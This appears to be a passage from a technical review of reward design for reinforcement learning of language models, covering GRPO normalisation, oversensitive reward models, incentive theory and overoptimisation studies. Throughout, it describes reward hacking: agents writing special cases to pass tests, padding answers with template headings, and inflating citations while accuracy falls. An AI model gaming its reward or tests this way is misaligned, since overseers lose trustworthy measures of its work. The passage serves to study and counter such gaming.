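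The inaccurate models led only temporarily. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a learned reward model and could start to fall as the policy gamed the score. In a second set of experiments with four public reward models, the least accurate one produced the highest reward variance for every policy tested and the largest rise in its own score, but the true reward did not rise to match.

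### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Razin and colleagues used a training method in their main experiments that subtracts a baseline but does not divide by the spread, $\sigma$. GRPO does divide by $\sigma$, which would cancel a uniform compression of the scores, just as it gave the four repairs marked 6.9 to 7.1 the same credits as those marked 6 to 8. But $\sigma$ is also small when all the answers are about equally good.

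Suppose the invoicing agent writes eight correct repairs. Seven score 0.800, and one scores 0.801 because its comments are slightly longer. The repair with longer comments gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each, the same as if it were the only working repair among the eight. Without dividing by $\sigma$, the advantages would be +0.000875 and −0.000125. Programmers usually add a small constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero, but the constant in Verma's code is one millionth, about 330 times smaller than $\sigma$ here, so it barely changes the result. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two answers in a group, the advantages depend on the sign of the gap between their scores and not on its size.

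Dividing by $\sigma$ does little harm to pass/fail scores. In a group of eight with at least one pass and one failure, $\sigma$ lies between 0.33 and 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that the scaling therefore varies by at most a factor of 1.51. The division mainly makes every update larger, nearly threefold when one answer in eight passes, according to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

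Verma warns that the division favours questions on which the answers almost all agree. A lone success among eight does get a larger advantage than a success in an evenly split group, where it would be +1. For the update as a whole, though, the warning goes too far. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with pass/fail rewards a group's total update is

$$g = \sigma\, \Delta s,$$

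where $\Delta s$ is the difference between the average gradient direction of the passes and that of the failures. For the same $\Delta s$, an evenly split group still has about 1.5 times the influence of a group split seven to one. Without the division, the factor would be $\sigma^2$ and the ratio about 2.3.

Finer scores set no such minimum on $\sigma$. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* considers a system that recommends items and earns, for each item, the share of 40 people who named it. If one list in a group contains an item that a single person named, and the other lists contain no named items, the first list gets the same advantage as if all 40 people had named that item. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on these fractions broke down after about 850 steps. In another model, with a control on list length, training went normally and dividing by $\sigma$ even helped, so the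 paper presents this amplification of small differences as a worst case. A designer can avoid it by dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, or by not dividing at all, as in the Dr. GRPO variant.

### Equally good answers with different scores

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good answers. They assume that the true quality $u$ of an answer takes only a few levels, since people can perceive only so many differences, while the score $r$ is continuous. Gaps in score up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$ count as ties. Two probabilities then describe the reward model:

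$$D(\varepsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

$$S(\varepsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

An evaluator's discriminative ability is the chance that it scores a better answer clearly higher, and its specificity is the chance that it gives two equally good answers about the same score. Benchmarks mostly measure discriminative ability, because each comparison is assumed to have a better answer.

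Viswanathan and colleagues use the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament has several events. They scored answers naming six champions and two players who won nothing there that year. Skywork V1, a leading reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of 25%.

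Suppose a model trained with GRPO produces five of the correct answers as one group. Skywork V1's scores then lead to these advantages:

| Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | −1.3 | +1.09 |
| Barbora Strýcová | −1.7 | +1.04 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | −8.2 | +0.14 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | −15.4 | −0.86 |
| Robert Farah | −19.3 | −1.40 |

If the first three had been right and the last two wrong, pass/fail scoring would have given the first three +0.82 each and the last two −1.22 each. The model therefore learns to avoid the men's doubles champions about as strongly as it would learn to avoid wrong answers.

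ArmoRM does worse on the Wimbledon prompt, with a discriminative ability of 58.3% and a specificity of 18.7%. Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the true reward in their experiments, so any difference in its scores for equally good answers counted as a real difference in quality. Their experiments therefore could not have detected the harm from oversensitivity.

To study the problem mathematically, Viswanathan and colleagues write the score as

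$$r = s\,u + d + \eta,$$

where $s$ is the gap between neighbouring quality levels, $d$ is a constant, and $\eta$ varies uniformly between $-s/2$ and $s/2$ from one answer to another. The last term is not random error. It depends on features of the answer, such as its style, and is the same each time the reward model scores that answer. Averaging repeated scores doesn't remove it, and a policy can learn to raise it.

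Since $\eta$ is always smaller than half a level, this reward model never ranks a worse answer above a better one. Yet no tolerance makes it good by both measures. For neighbouring levels, with $\varepsilon$ in units of $s$,

$$D(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}, \qquad S(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon(2 - \varepsilon).$$

At zero tolerance, discriminative ability is 1 and specificity is 0. Their average reaches its maximum of 5/6 at a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 2/3$, where they are 7/9 and 8/9 respectively. If there are only two levels of quality, a pass/fail threshold halfway between them makes both measures 1.

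The pass/fail verdict is a garbling of the raw score, but in this model it loses no information about quality. Once the designer knows which side of the threshold an answer falls on, the exact score adds only information about $\eta$. That information is useless for setting rewards, just as the manager's random approvals of repairs were useless for setting the contractor's pay.

If $\eta$ follows a bell curve instead, the levels overlap and a threshold does lose information. When the two levels are two standard deviations apart, the raw score ranks 92% of unequal pairs correctly, while a threshold at the midpoint ranks only 71% correctly. Most of the rest are ties, and the share of pairs in the wrong order falls from about 8% to 2.5%. The threshold also gives equal scores to 73% of equally good pairs, while the raw score does so for none. Viswanathan and colleagues proved that the average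 of the two measures improves at every tolerance below one level, but a designer who cares more about ranking than about ties might still prefer the raw score.

### Sorting scores into clusters

In practice the designer doesn't know where one level of quality ends and the next begins. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate this for each group of answers from the reward model's own uncertainty:

1. Score each answer several times, each time switching off a random 2% of the reward model's internal units. Engineers call this technique dropout. Four repetitions were enough.
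2. From the spread of these scores, estimate for each pair of answers the probability that their scores differ by less than a chosen margin $\Delta$.
3. Group the answers into clusters so that, within a cluster, this probability exceeds a chosen level for every pair.
4. Rank the clusters by average score and use the rank, a whole number, as the reward.

They tested the method on four reward models, using benchmark questions with several correct answers.

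| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Clustered | Specificity, raw | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

The average of the two measures rose for all four models. Accuracy on the benchmark's own measure, which requires every correct answer to outscore every wrong one, fell slightly for the Skywork models but dropped from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM. Simply averaging the four dropout scores brought no general improvement, as one would expect if the unwanted differences are consistent.

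These measures matter only if they lead to better-trained agents. In a controlled experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model with a known flaw. In 80% of its training pairs, the preferred answer was the one that followed the instructions correctly. In the other 20%, both answers were equally correct and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". A language model trained on the raw scores first became better at following instructions, then worse as it hedged more. Asked a riddle whose answer it took to be a casino, it eventually wrote "You may be a mystery but you can guess possibly". When trained on clustered scores, the model hedged a little and kept its accuracy.

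They also trained on ordinary prompts with the four public reward models, using two strengths of the penalty for drifting from the original model and three runs of each version. On tests of mathematics and instruction-following, clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons. They report no significant losses in the other 14, but this is a weak guarantee with only three runs. In one comparison, the average mathematics score fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because a single clustered run broke down, and that breakdown made the standard deviation so large that the fall does not count as significant.

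Some of the gains also came from limiting the damage done by training. With GRM and the weaker penalty, clustering raised the mathematics score from 39.5% to 45.9%, which was still below the model's 47.2% before any training. All the runs used GRPO and started from the same language model, so they don't show how much oversensitivity would matter under a method that skips the division.

*Echo-N1* (2025) supports the result for a model trained in empathetic conversation. It compared a reward model's continuous estimate of the chance that an answer beats a reference answer with a discrete version of the same judgement. The model trained on the discrete reward was better and began gaming its reward later.

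### Which differences should count

Razin and colleagues want more variance in the reward, whereas Viswanathan and colleagues remove some of it. The two positions fit together once the variance is split into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[r \mid u]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid u)\big]$$

Some of the variance in scores comes from differences between levels of quality, and the rest comes from differences within a level. Razin and colleagues' bound depends on the total variance, so training is slow when both parts are small. But a policy that exploits differences within a level raises its score without improving its answers. This would explain why, in their data, variance and accuracy together predicted the gain in true reward better than variance alone.

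The balance between the two parts of the variance changes during training. In Viswanathan and colleagues' model with two levels of quality, if a share $p$ of the answers is good, the variance between levels is $p(1-p)s^2$ and the variance within levels is $s^2/12$. Differences within a level account for 25% of the total variance when half the answers are good, 48% when 90% are good, and 89% when 99% are good. As the agent improves, more of the variation in its reward comes from features that don't matter. The hedging experiment followed this pattern, as accuracy rose at first and later fell.

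A group with identical scores is therefore not always wasted. When all eight attempts succeed equally well, there is nothing to learn, so zero is the correct advantage for each. Pass/fail scoring does lose useful information when all eight fail but one came close. Shum and colleagues object that test verdicts cannot separate two successes, but this matters only when one success is better in a way the designer cares about.

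To place thresholds well, the designer has to know how many levels of quality a prompt allows and which scores correspond to each. Both can vary by prompt. An answer to a question about Wimbledon is either right or wrong, while a bug fix may fall at one of several levels in between. The same score can also belong to a good answer to one prompt and a bad answer to another.

A misplaced threshold can be worse than none. Viswanathan and colleagues calculate that two equally good answers land on opposite sides of it with probability

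$$\max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2} - 2\delta^2\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the distance between the threshold and that level's average score, in units of $s$. At the correct place, halfway between two levels, $\delta$ is 1/2 and the probability is zero. If the designer sets the threshold a quarter of a level too high, a quarter of the good answers fail, and 37.5% of pairs of good answers get different rewards. If it lies at the average score of the good answers, half of them fail. The error is also larger than before, because a slight difference in style now decides between full reward and none.

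A threshold that is too strict also brings back groups in which every answer fails. If 5% of answers pass, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no passing answer. Setting the threshold at each group's median avoids this by passing half the answers, whatever their quality. On the benchmark, the median threshold lowered Skywork V1's discriminative ability from 99.2% to 67.6%.

Clustering adapts to each group but still needs a margin, $\Delta$. Viswanathan and colleagues chose it with the help of 13 handwritten prompts, and used 10 points for Skywork V1. If we take the Wimbledon scores at face value, that margin would put both men's doubles champions in the same cluster as the two wrong answers. Clustering cannot correct scores that place good answers among bad ones, though it can remove small unjustified gaps.

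### Pass/fail or partial credit in practice

Verma, drawing on training runs on one or a few graphics processors, bases the choice on how often the agent already succeeds. Pass/fail works if the task has a definite right answer and the agent finds it some of the time. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, using a strict check of the final answer. Its test score rose from 81.7% to 94.6% in 100 steps and then stayed level. If the agent almost never succeeds, Verma recommends giving partial credit or training the agent on worked examples until it succeeds occasionally.

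Partial credit is safer when the agent can't earn it without getting closer to the goal. When a model has to draw a box around an object in a picture, the designer can score the area its box shares with the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Verma considers this nearly ideal, because a box with more overlap is a better box. But scoring an arithmetic answer by how close it is to the correct number can reward a wrong method that happens to land nearby.

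Verma also advises scoring a few handmade answers before training, including good ones, bad ones and near misses. Pairs of equally good answers in different styles would be a useful addition, since a large gap between their scores would reveal the evaluator's oversensitivity to style before the agent could exploit it.

A finer score can cause problems when it measures something other than correctness. Verma trained a search agent to look up facts and then answer questions. Its progress stalled under pass/fail rewards, so Verma switched to partial credit for the words that its answer shared with the correct one. This restored differences in reward within groups, but an agent trained on word overlap alone began to make needless searches, and its training collapsed. Verma also reports that the reward held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

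## Signals that measure only part of the task

Word overlap measures only part of what makes an answer good, so a still finer scale would not have helped Verma's search agent. In economists' standard model of this problem, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the performance measure weights those tasks differently than the employer does. The model builds on Holmström and Milgrom (1991) and Baker (1992), and *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) uses a version that can be stated in a few lines.

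### Paying for the wrong mixture of work

Suppose the invoicing agent can put effort $a_1$ into repairing the discount arithmetic and $a_2$ into writing special cases for the tests. Write $a = (a_1, a_2)$. The work is worth $f \cdot a = f_1 a_1 + f_2 a_2$ to the company and scores $g \cdot a$ points, while effort costs $|a|^2/2 = (a_1^2 + a_2^2)/2$. If each point earns a reward of $b$, the agent maximises

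$$b\, g \cdot a - \tfrac{1}{2}|a|^2,$$

which gives $a = bg$. The agent divides its effort according to $g$ alone, and $f$ has no influence. The surplus, meaning the value of the work minus the cost of the effort, is

$$S(b) = b\, f \cdot g - \tfrac{1}{2} b^2 |g|^2.$$

Customers gain nothing from special cases, so $f = (1, 0)$. If a unit of effort on special cases raises the score twice as much as a unit on repairs, then $g = (1, 2)$ and $S(b) = b - 2.5b^2$.

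| Reward weight $b$ | Repairs | Special cases | Score | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5.0 | −1.5 |

The best weight is $f \cdot g/|g|^2 = 0.2$. At 0.4 the company only breaks even, and at 1 it loses 1.5, even though the score is the highest in the table. If the company could reward repairs directly, a weight of 1 would bring a surplus of 0.5. By rewarding this score instead, it can get at most a fifth of that. This fraction equals the squared cosine of the angle between $f$ and $g$, and Kaarbøe and Olsen use the angle to measure how distorted a performance measure is.

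The surplus is net of effort because an employer has to compensate a worker for it. A learned agent doesn't tire, but its turns and tokens cost money, and somebody has to maintain the special cases it leaves in the program. If gaming costs the designer nothing, the value of the work, $f \cdot a = b$, grows with the weight.

### More precision can mean more gaming

Now let random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ affect the score, and let the agent be a worker with risk aversion $r$. The risk adds $b^2 r\sigma^2/2$ to the costs, and the best weight and surplus become

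$$b^* = \frac{f \cdot g}{|g|^2 + r\sigma^2}, \qquad S^* = \frac{(f \cdot g)^2}{2\,(|g|^2 + r\sigma^2)}.$$

If $r\sigma^2 = 5$, the best weight is 0.1, the worker's effort on special cases is 0.2 and the surplus is 0.05. Removing the noise doubles all three, to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, so gaming increases along with the surplus. A company that sees more gaming after hiring a more consistent reviewer therefore can't conclude that the reviewer was a mistake.

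The basic policy-gradient update has no risk aversion, so a more precise score affects training by speeding it up. With $b = 1$ and exact gradients, the agent's effort moves in a straight line from zero towards $g$. The surplus peaks a fifth of the way along and turns negative after two fifths. Training takes more runs to cover the same distance when the score is noisy, so with a fixed number of runs, a more precise score may move the agent past the peak. Whether precision helps then depends on whether the designer has set the weight properly.

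For some scores the proper weight is zero. Suppose each special case also breaks another customer's invoice, so that $f = (1, -1)$ while $g$ is still $(1, 2)$. At a weight of 0.2, the work is now worth −0.2 and the surplus is −0.3. Every positive weight produces a loss, however precise the score is. The formula gives a weight of −0.2, which penalises high scores, but an agent that cannot write fewer than zero special cases would respond by doing nothing. The score still contains information about what the agent did, so the company might use it to decide which repairs to read closely. Kaarbøe and Olsen mention a similar case from Baker's later work, in which a school system tests its pupils but keeps the results out of teachers' pay because teachers would otherwise teach to the test.

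### Wider coverage, and whether it can keep up

A second score can repair the incentive. If a reviewer counts special cases, the count has the vector $h = (0, 1)$. A weight of 1 on the tests and −2 on the count gives

$$a = (1, 2) - 2\,(0, 1) = (1, 0),$$

and the full surplus of 0.5. With noiseless scores, the designer can steer the agent towards any weighted sum of their vectors and nowhere else, so one more score can never lower the best attainable surplus. Badly weighted, it can easily lower the actual one. Had the company started with a perfect score, $(1, 0)$, and added with equal weight a mark for apparent thoroughness that only special cases raise, the surplus would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.

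Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that evaluators will always leave something out and that agents with many tools make the problem worse. They assume that quality has $N$ dimensions, that the evaluation covers only $K$ of them, that the agent responds to it, and that effort is limited. If dimension $i$ has true weight $w_i$ and reward weight $r_i$, the agent behaves as though its weight were

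$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i, \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the reward drives behaviour in place of the designer's true aims. The ratio $\tilde w_i / w_i$ is lowest for the uncovered dimensions, and Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into them than the designer would want, and usually puts in less. They acknowledge that this is an instance of Holmström and Milgrom's result, but they add a way to use it. A designer who can inspect the reward model and compare the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation can estimate each ratio before deployment and see where the agent is likely to put in too much or too little effort.

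Their claim about tools depends on a fifth assumption, that interactions between tools create new dimensions of quality. With $T$ tools there are at least $T + \alpha T(T-1)/2$ dimensions, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of pairs that interact. If a fifth of pairs interact, 10 tools give at least 19 dimensions and 100 tools at least 1,090. A budget large enough to evaluate 1.5 dimensions per tool covers at most 79% of them with 10 tools and 14% with 100. Coverage tends to zero as the number of tools grows, as long as the budget grows more slowly than the square of that number.

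That much follows from the assumptions, although the model counts each interaction separately, while one test of the finished program may exercise dozens at once. Wang and Huang also conclude that distortion grows without limit, but this relies on distortion always rising as coverage falls, which their first result doesn't establish. The entries below give the value of the agent's work as a share of the best possible, for a case that satisfies their assumptions, with equally valuable dimensions, quality equal to the square root of effort, and $\lambda = 0.5$.

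| Dimensions covered | Reward weight equals true weight on covered dimensions | Same total reward, concentrated on covered dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| 10% | 96.5% | 55.5% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 19.7% |

In the middle column, the loss shrinks because the reward covers too little of the task to cause much distortion. In the right-hand column, the loss grows, as Wang and Huang expect. Their conclusion therefore depends on how the total reward changes as coverage falls, which the assumptions don't specify. GRPO, which rescales rewards to a fixed spread, is probably closer to the right-hand column.

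Wang and Huang also count a single overall score as covering one dimension, however thorough the evaluator, and infer that it controls a vanishing fraction of quality. The multitask model contradicts this inference, because a single score with $g = f$ achieves the whole surplus of 0.5. How well the score weighs the dimensions matters more than how many numbers it reports. Wang and Huang ran no experiments, but they propose giving the same model increasingly large sets of tools and measuring its quality on dimensions that the reward ignores.

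### Scores that fail on behaviour training discovers

In the multitask model, the vector $g$ is fixed, so a designer who knew it could choose the right weight in advance. In practice, the designer knows how the score relates to quality only for behaviour the agent already shows. The case for sharper signals relied on the same relation holding for behaviour the agent has yet to try. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which it doesn't hold. The score is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, and output C has a lot of that feature.

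| Output | Probability before training | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Nearly everything the untrained policy writes is A or B, and the score ranks those two correctly. To see what training does, suppose the designer maximises the average score minus a penalty for departing from the original policy $\pi_0$. The usual penalty is a coefficient $\kappa$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

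$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

which is zero when the policies agree and which researchers measure in nats when the logarithm is natural. The best policy under this penalty has $\pi(y)$ proportional to $\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\kappa}$, where $r(y)$ is the score. Applied to the example, that rule gives the following.

| Penalty $\kappa$ | Probability of C | Average score | Average true quality |
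|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.036 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Mild optimisation mostly replaces B with A, which scores 0.14 higher. Once B is gone, stronger optimisation replaces A with C, which scores 0.02 higher than A despite being worse. Quality peaks about 0.6 nats from the original policy, but the designer would see only the score column, where the values keep rising after that point.

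A 2022 paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton made this rise and fall well known. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) recount in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the paper used a fixed reward model in place of human judges, so that the true, or "gold", reward was known. The gold reward rose with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point and later declined.

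### Why an imperfect score need not cause a decline

In the same year, Skalse and colleagues asked when a designer could rule out such a decline. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. According to Aouad and colleagues, Skalse and colleagues found that, apart from trivial cases, an unhackable proxy must rank policies exactly as the true reward does. In the multitask model with unrestricted actions, this means that $g$ is a positive multiple of $f$. The score $(1, 2)$ is hackable because moving a unit of effort from repairs to special cases raises the score from 1 to 2 and lowers the true value from 1 to 0.

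This condition is demanding because it covers every possible policy, while training visits only a few. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) notes that a score equal to the true reward plus a constant is wrong everywhere but still harmless. Wahi also summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found that when methods select among a model's outputs, true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of such methods, but this would be misleading as a general rule for imperfect scores.

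Small changes to the three-output example produce the other shapes. If C scores 0.61 instead of 0.64, which is still far too high, A becomes the highest-scoring output, and true quality climbs steadily towards 0.9 however hard the designer optimises. If C scores 0.64 but the policy starts with 98% A and 2% C, quality falls from the beginning because there is no B to replace. If that policy also has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a perfect output that scores 0.70, quality first falls as C spreads and later recovers to 1.

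Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which scoring errors matter to a policy-gradient learner. Every output has a number, its logit, that determines its probability. In the simplest case, where outputs share no features, the logit changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

with $\bar r$ the policy's current average score. An output that scores below the starting average loses probability, so it usually makes little difference whether its score is slightly too low or much too low. B is in this position in the example. Errors on very improbable outputs also have little effect, because $\pi(y)$ multiplies the rate. But the bound that Shang and colleagues prove for improbable outputs requires an initial probability that shrinks exponentially with training time, so an exploit that is harmless in a short run may still take over a long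 one.

Some scoring errors can help training. Suppose 89% of a policy's outputs are worth 0, 10% are worth 0.5 and 1% are worth 1. With accurate scores, the average is 0.06. Each output gains at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its score and the average, which is 0.044 for the mediocre output and 0.0094 for the excellent one. The mediocre output gains almost five times as fast, and Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stall around such outputs for arbitrarily long. If the mediocre output were wrongly scored 0, the rates would be −0.001 and 0.0099, and training would favour the excellent output from the start. Verma advises giving partial credit when the agent almost never succeeds, but Shang and colleagues found that partial credit can hurt if the agent is much more likely to write partly correct answers than fully correct ones. Their proofs cover a single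 prompt and a simplified policy with exact gradients.

### How far a given reward model can take a policy

More training data makes a reward model more accurate, which should let the designer optimise harder. Aouad and colleagues calculated how much harder. In their model the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the designer learns about them from $M$ comparisons between pairs. A fraction $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt. A policy within KL divergence $K$ of the original can then gain at most

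$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The first term limits how selective the policy can be. With 2 nats of divergence, the policy can gain at most $2\sigma$, and a gain of $4\sigma$ takes 8 nats. The second term comes from the data, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of them relevant, and the best of $n$ draws from a bell curve lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average. Beyond the point where the two terms are equal, further divergence brings no guaranteed gain and exposes the policy to the reward model's errors. The divergence worth allowing grows with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons justify allowing about 2.3 more nats.

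To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained much smaller proxy models on $M$ of its comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. They generated up to 8,192 responses to each test prompt, returned the one with the highest proxy score, and recorded the largest gold reward they could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that reward, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve in $\log M$ fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and the experiments clearly separated the two forms only for larger proxies. Either way, the returns from more comparisons are small. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40%.

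All of these experiments select or reweight existing responses rather than train a policy. The gold judge's labels also reflect everything that counts as quality in the experiment, so the proxy's errors come from too little data or too small a model. If the labels all omitted the same part of quality, adding more of them would make the proxy more precise, but it would still not measure that part.

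### Holding the policy close to where it started

In the multitask model, a KL penalty and a lower reward weight have the same effect. If the current and original policies both draw actions from normal distributions with variance 1 in each direction, with means $a$ and zero respectively, the KL divergence between them is $|a|^2/2$. Maximising $g \cdot a - \kappa |a|^2/2$ gives $a = g/\kappa$, so the best weight of 0.2 corresponds to a penalty coefficient of 5. Under GRPO only the penalty works, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels a lower reward weight.

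A weak penalty may not prevent much gaming. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded only the number of citations and legal terms and the length of the answer. They set the penalty coefficient to 0.02, while GRPO's advantages are typically around 1 in size. As the reward rose, accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

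After training, the model gave a properly formatted answer only 10.9% of the time, down from 90.0%. Sahoo and Shenk had limited responses to 256 tokens and asked for the answer on the last line, but they rewarded length up to about 308 words, which is more than the limit allows. By the second half of training, the average response was 250 tokens long, so the limit probably cut off the final line in many cases. They also give a proof that never answering is the best response to this reward. Under the proof's assumptions, however, a long response that ends in an answer earns just as much, and answering lowers the reward only because of the token limit. Testing with a longer limit would show whether the model had learned to avoid answering or had run out of room, but they leave that test to future work.

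Even a strong penalty protects mainly against exploits that are rare under the original policy. A policy that always produces one output has a KL divergence of $\log(1/\pi_0)$ nats from the original, where $\pi_0$ is that output's original probability. For output C, at 2%, that is 3.9 nats, but it would be only 1.2 if the original policy wrote C 30% of the time. Wahi makes the general point that a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit close to the starting policy, while a large change may go in a direction where the score is accurate.

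### Stopping early, or dropping criteria at random

A designer can also stop training at the peak, but needs a second judge to find it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked a second judge's scores while training a model with rubrics. A rubric lists criteria for one prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of those criteria that a language model marks as met. Designers use rubrics for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. GPT-4o mini, a cheap judge, supplied the reward. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, also graded the model's answers on separate benchmarks.

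For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late in training, answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. These satisfy criteria such as "well-organized" that recur across many prompts, so the same template earns reward on all those prompts.

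Yang and colleagues propose removing a random part of the rubric from the reward at each step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same shortened rubric so that their scores remain comparable. If we ignore GRPO's division by the standard deviation, this shrinks every answer's expected advantage by the same factor, but it adds more noise when the advantage depends on only a few criteria. Suppose one answer beats its group by 10 points through a single heavily weighted criterion, and another through ten criteria worth a point each. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of removal, both answers keep an average lead of 5 points, but the standard deviation of that lead is 5 for the first and about 1.6 for the second. The model should therefore learn tricks that exploit one criterion more slowly than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established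 result.

The figures below are the stronger judge's average scores between steps 400 and 600.

| Model size | Medical, full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science, full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

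Dropping criteria hardly changed the peak scores and mainly slowed the later decline. Stopping the 8-billion-parameter science run at its peak would have kept the score near 67.5%, about ten points above the average late in training with dropout. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping, because the same grades were used to choose the best checkpoint and to score it. Dropout is more useful to a designer who can't afford the stronger judge or doesn't trust it to find the peak.

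Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, presumably because the remaining criteria no longer covered the task. Giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most also did worse, scoring 27.0% against 28.2% on the medical questions. Xu and colleagues gained from a similar idea, giving more weight to tests that few coding attempts pass. The results may differ partly because a template can satisfy a lenient judge but cannot pass a hard test.

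Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which makes random removal less effective. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and removed whole groups, which raised the stronger judge's average score by 0.8 to 2.8 points. Nearly all these results come from single runs. In the one setting with repeats, two runs with ordinary random removal differed by 3.1 points, more than any of the gains from grouping.

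### Rewarding what an answer leaves out

A rubric mostly lists what an answer should contain, so padding costs nothing and may happen to satisfy another criterion. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, describe the usual rubric reward as a measure of recall, the share of the wanted content that is present. They add a measure of precision, in a different sense from low noise: the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. Their reward, called FORK, is

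$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\beta^2\,\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to recall.

A language model judges whether each sentence is correct. For necessity, the sentences that address a criterion split one unit of credit equally, so three sentences that make the same point get a third each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit from all criteria reaches a threshold that the grader sets for that answer.

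Ryu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with several rewards and had GPT-5.4 compare its answers with the untrained model's. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answer.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| usual rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
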